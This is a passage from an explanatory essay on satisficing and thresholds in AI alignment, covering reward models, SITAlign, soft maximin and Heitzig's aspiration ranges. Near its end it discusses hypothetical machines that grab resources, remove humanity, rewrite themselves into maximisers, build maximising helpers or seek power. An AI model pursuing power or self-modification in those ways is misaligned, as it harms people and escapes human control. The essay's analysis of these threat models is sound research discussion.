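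In *Perceptions of Compromise*, a short conference abstract, Moore, Levine and Choi (2024) therefore report that people and capable models both prefer the Nash product's approach. But in the full paper, when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus chose it only about half the time, compared with 64 per cent for people. GPT-4 did better when the benefits were random numbers from 1 to 101. It could also usually identify the proposal with the largest sum or product when asked directly, so an inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain its choices.

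## AI systems built to meet thresholds

Companies that build chatbots also have to combine many people's values, usually without choosing a voting rule. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Most companies then depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score higher.

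The reward model usually rests on a formula for the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores. Suppose 100 people compare a warm answer with a plain one, and 60 pick the warm one. The formula then gives the warm answer a score about 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same whether all 100 people hardly cared and each had a 60 per cent chance of picking the warm answer, or the 40 who picked the plain answer couldn't stand the warm one.

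Training can then turn a small majority into near unanimity. Companies normally limit how far training moves a chatbot from its original behaviour. In the standard formula, the chance of each answer is proportional to its original chance times exp(s/β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. If the chatbot started out equally likely to be warm or plain, it will be warm 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

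A single score for each option also can't represent majority preferences that form a circle. If the three colleagues with the radio compared their stations in pairs, each station would beat one rival by two to one and lose to the other by the same margin. The best-fitting scores would be equal, just as they would be if nobody minded which station was on.

### What a comparison assumes about people

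The formula treats people as maximisers who sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give its general form, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × expected worth)

When this β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best option systematically. For example, people satisfice, and they react differently to the same facts when the wording changes. A reader who always trusts the longer answer is making a systematic error, and the reward model will learn that longer answers are better.

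Researchers could build known biases into the model, but they might miss some. They could try to learn people's biases and preferences together, but very different combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour. A man who always takes an apple instead of a pear may like apples and choose well, or like pears and choose badly every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out perverse explanations like the second.

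Satisficing may cause less trouble when a reader compares two answers than when they shop, because they already have both answers and don't have to search. The larger problem is that nobody asks whether either answer is good enough. Suppose two readers would both rate one answer 3 and the other 4, but the first needs at least 6 and the second needs at least 2. Both pick the answer rated 4, although the first is unhappy with both answers and the second would have been content with either. Comparisons don't record which options are acceptable. Approval ballots do, but they don't record which acceptable option a person prefers.

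Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system follow those standards instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Patients similarly expect a doctor to follow medical standards, regardless of what patients prefer on average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect there to be many systems with different standards, so that people with different aims needn't agree on one. The approach seems most promising for narrow jobs. The standards for a general assistant that answers questions about religion, politics and sex may be as hard to agree on as the answers.

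In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about giving AI human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences instead. Each paper cites at least one of four influential papers, most of which are about training AI systems on human preferences, so they were likely to find a lot about preferences. Their sample ends in 2024.

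### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people say when they don't have to choose between two answers. They used an existing survey that asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to write two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. They then sorted the requests by the values expressed.

Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49 per cent, and nobody opposed it. No other value reached 25 per cent. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. A chatbot that reports only the consensus would satisfy the first group but annoy the third.

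People disagreed openly about two other features.

| | Share who mentioned it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Restrictions on what the AI will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The low shares may understate how many people care, because answers averaged only 40 words and someone who didn't mention politeness may still expect it. The participants were English-speaking online workers, few of them from poorer countries. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

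Many requests were rules or conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". Requests like this can reduce conflict, because a chatbot can be warm with one person and plain with another. Restrictions meant to cover everyone are harder to satisfy with personal settings. A woman who wants no chatbot to help anyone build a bomb won't be satisfied by a setting that applies only to her.

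People may also pick something different from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at 50 conversations between participants and chatbots and found 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the person picked the answer with the most errors. The sample is small, but it shows how training on people's choices could make a chatbot less truthful even if everyone wanted the truth.

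### Raising one score and setting a floor for another

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), by Chehade and colleagues, proposes a method called SITAlign that maximises one score while keeping others above thresholds. SITAlign doesn't retrain the chatbot. It steers each answer while the chatbot is writing it. At each step it takes ten likely next tokens and estimates how the finished answer would score if it continued with each one. It then picks a token with probability proportional to

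original probability × exp((Q₁ + λQ₂) / β)

Q₁ might be the expected helpfulness score and Q₂ the expected harmlessness score. Again, β limits how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. The number λ is zero if the answer is on course to meet the harmlessness threshold anyway, and rises as the threshold becomes harder to meet.

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give a blunt answer or a careful one, and β is 1. The blunt answer scores 8 for helpfulness and −16 for harmlessness, and the careful one scores 6 and −8. If λ were zero, the chatbot would be blunt 88 per cent of the time. If the harmlessness threshold is −12, λ has to be 1/4. Both answers then total 4, so the chatbot gives each half the time and harmlessness averages −12. Half the answers still score −16 for harmlessness, because the threshold applies to the average. In practice, SITAlign uses a quick approximation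 of λ, so it may not meet the threshold exactly.

The researchers tested SITAlign on three small language models from 2023.

| Prompts | Language model | Score to raise | Score with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Quality of summary | Faithfulness to the original |

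GPT-4 compared each answer with one from the unsteered model. The researchers counted how often the steered answer won or tied, and set the threshold so that this happened half the time on the second score. They also tested a rival method that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than the rival's in the first test and about 10 per cent higher in the second.

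However, the rival did better on the scores that had thresholds. A safer but less helpful chatbot and a more helpful but less safe one may differ only in how they balance the two goals, and changing the rival's weights might have brought the results closer together. SITAlign also uses a weighted sum, with λ as the weight. Its advantage is that a person can set a level of harmlessness without saying how much helpfulness each unit of harmlessness is worth.

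In these tests, SITAlign sets a threshold only for the second score and still maximises helpfulness. Simon's rule would set an aspiration level for helpfulness too, and accept any answer that met both.

### Penalising shortfalls

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted to protect every goal without fixing a threshold for each. They pointed out that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that it seems odd to care a great deal about a goal just below a line and not at all just above it. In their most successful design, a score of x on a goal counts as

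ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(x × −1) otherwise

and the machine adds up the results. Gains count for less and less, while losses count for more and more. The table compares this with a plain sum and with strict maximin, which looks only at an option's lowest score.

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Plain sum | Lowest score | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big gain, big loss | 10 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −4.0 |
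| Big gain, tiny loss | 20 | −0.1 | 19.9 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Small gain on both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative was to do nothing, a machine that used the plain sum would accept the big loss, while a soft-maximin machine would do nothing. A strict-maximin machine would do nothing rather than accept even the tiny loss. With dozens of goals, nearly every action would set at least one back slightly, so a strict-maximin machine might hardly ever act.

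Smith and colleagues tested soft maximin in four simple computer worlds and compared it with a method that uses thresholds. In one world, a program had to deliver bottles without dropping and breaking any. Both methods eventually learned all the tasks about equally well, but they made different numbers of mistakes while learning. During that period, soft maximin averaged 5.6 points on the bottle task and the threshold method averaged 2.6. Their scores were close in the other worlds.

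Results also depended on the units. When the researchers multiplied the penalty for broken bottles by 100, soft maximin averaged −4.3 points and the threshold method −0.2. Similarly, measuring Goal 2 in the table in units thirty times smaller would turn the tiny loss into −3 and lower the option's score from 2.9 to about −16. So designers who avoid thresholds still have to choose units and decide what counts as zero.

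### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, who proposed building machines that don't optimise, has since worked out a design with colleagues. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a machine that is given a range of acceptable totals for one or more quantities and must act so that the expected totals fall within it. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than a euro each.

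With a single quantity, the machine works roughly like this:

1. It picks a possible action, by whatever method its designers like.
2. It works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after that action.
3. If these are compatible with the acceptable range, it can take the action. If they would take it too far one way, it mixes the action with another that leads the other way, and chooses between them at random with suitable odds.
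4. It works out what range is still acceptable for the remaining steps, and repeats.

Suppose a machine orders apples for a school kitchen over two weeks. It can order 0, 50 or 80 crates a week, and the expected total should be between 90 and 110. If it orders 80 in the first week, it needs to order 10 to 30 on average in the second. None of the three order sizes is in that range, so it might order 50 crates with a probability of 60 per cent and none otherwise. The expected total is then 80 + 30 = 110, which is acceptable.

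But the school will actually get either 130 crates or 80, both outside the range. Ordering 50 crates each week would give exactly 100. Dima and colleagues suggest that designers use the freedom in the first step to prefer actions with predictable results, or actions that are close to what people normally do and unlikely to leave the world in disorder.

A machine told to order at least 90 crates could satisfy that instruction by ordering 160, the most it can, but 160 is above the range. Heitzig's design differs from ordinary satisficing mainly in that it sets a range rather than only a minimum.

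Dima and colleagues prove that the machine succeeds whenever the request is achievable and the machine's model of the world is correct. Their proof covers worlds with a finite number of situations, none of which can occur twice. Their preliminary experiments suggest that a machine could learn the method for a single quantity without a complete model. The paper doesn't test whether the suggested precautions make a machine safer.

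### Because people satisfice, or because the measure is wrong

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* justifies thresholds partly by appealing to Simon. It argues that people improve what matters most to them and accept enough of everything else, so a chatbot should do the same. This holds only if people want no more than enough of those other things, and the experiments on search provide very little evidence of that. If people stop early only because looking further takes time, that is no reason for an assistant that can check every restaurant in town in a second to stop early too.

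In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig argues that nobody can specify human welfare well enough for a machine to maximise it safely, since theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. The machine would instead maximise an imperfect substitute, which will tend to produce a poor result for human welfare itself. This argument doesn't depend on how people choose.

For example, a tutoring program can measure how many hours a girl practises the violin but not how much good the practice does her. Suppose h hours a day do her 6h − h² units of good. Three hours are then best and do her 9 units of good. If the program maximises hours and can get her to practise for twelve, it does her 72 units of harm. If it keeps her between two and four hours, it does her between 8 and 9 units of good. This would be true even if the girl always wanted to be a better violinist and would never consider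 herself good enough.

A range helps here only because somebody knows roughly where practice stops being useful. A father who asked for eight to ten hours would also harm her. And when a measure is good, stopping early gives up some of the benefit. One reader asked Heitzig whether his machine would refuse to find the cheapest flight from London to New York. Letting a program find the lowest price on a list seems to carry little danger.

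The argument from bad measures also applies to the half of SITAlign that maximises. A helpfulness score has errors, and a chatbot that raises it as far as possible may do so through those errors rather than by being more helpful. Keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour gives some protection. Whether SITAlign reduces this problem is, according to the paper, an important question for future work.

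### Would such a machine end up maximising anyway?

Heitzig also answered critics who said that everything maximises something, but other objections concern what a satisficing machine would actually do.

One objection is that a machine built to meet a threshold might still maximise its chance of success. A machine told to make a billion paperclips might finish and then use every resource it could get to guard and recount them, because it could never be certain it had succeeded. A commenter on *My lab's small AI safety agenda* worried that it might get rid of humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig replied that, in his design, the person giving the instruction also sets the chance of success, well below 100 per cent, so the machine has no reason to pursue the last fraction of a per cent. This answers the objection for paperclips, but we might not want to set the chance of success that low for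 a machine that runs a nuclear reactor.

Stuart Armstrong raised another objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example is a machine whose goal is met once the expected number of paperclips reaches 9, for instance because it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It doesn't need to recount them. But if it can change its own program, it can also reach 9 by turning itself into a maximiser. The rule "at least 9" allows this, because a maximiser would be expected to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer.

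This shows that a satisficer could become a maximiser, but not that it would. Many other plans also reach 9, and the rule allows any of them, so the outcome depends on how the machine picks. One proposal is to choose at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the plans that people might ordinarily come up with. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance of picking it is then at most one in 10,000, whereas a machine that searched for the best plan might pick it every time.

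Heitzig's range is a stronger reply, because if the expected number of paperclips has to be between 9 and 11, a machine that turned itself into a paperclip maximiser would overshoot and fail. But the machine could still build a helper that maximised something else, such as the accuracy of the count.

The commenter who worried about the billion paperclips also thought that maximising was a distraction and that the danger comes from any highly capable machine whose goals differ from ours. The commenter argued that power would be useful to such a machine whether or not its goals were limited. In the commenter's view, a world that was 10 per cent paperclips and 90 per cent other things we don't care about would also be no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive in the 10 per cent world, and that he had seen no formal argument that a machine that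 doesn't maximise would be just as likely to seek power.

Heitzig and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter later said that goals without limits are a very big part of the problem, and Heitzig had never claimed that removing maximisation was enough to make AI safe. He added that people's goals differ, so no machine could match everyone's. Limiting what a machine does can reduce the damage when its goal is wrong, but only if the limit itself is harmless. For example, a great many people would starve if a machine aimed to use exactly half the world's farmland for paperclip factories, even though it would not be maximising anything.

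### Who decides what is enough

Setting a threshold means judging how much harm to accept. The harmlessness scores in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* ran from −36 to 0. The researchers had GPT-4 judge answers across this range, and it considered more than 90 per cent of those scoring −12 or above harmless. They took −12 as a reasonable threshold, and so accepted that GPT-4 would consider up to about one in ten of the answers meeting it harmful. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might accept only one in a thousand, while a novelist writing about murder might accept far more than one in ten.

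To pass its test, SITAlign had to do at least as well as the unsteered model half the time. This test also compares two models rather than setting a required level of safety, so a steered model could pass and still be dangerous if the unsteered one were dangerous.

Because SITAlign works while the chatbot is answering, each person could in principle have their own thresholds. That would suit the novelist and the parent, and people who disagree about whether a chatbot should sound human, but not a dispute about bomb-making, where other people bear the risk. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal by Kirk and colleagues for "personalisation within bounds", in which people adjust a chatbot to their taste within rules set by the community.

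The community then has to agree on the bounds, and no voting rule makes that easy. Using the median preferred threshold would leave up to half of the people wanting a stricter one, while satisfying the most cautious person would let that person veto almost anything. Maximising the Nash product would require a measure of how much each person gains. If officials averaged everyone's answers, a man who wanted a threshold of −12 would have a reason to ask for −2, much as Nadia could gain by exaggerating what she needed from a flat.
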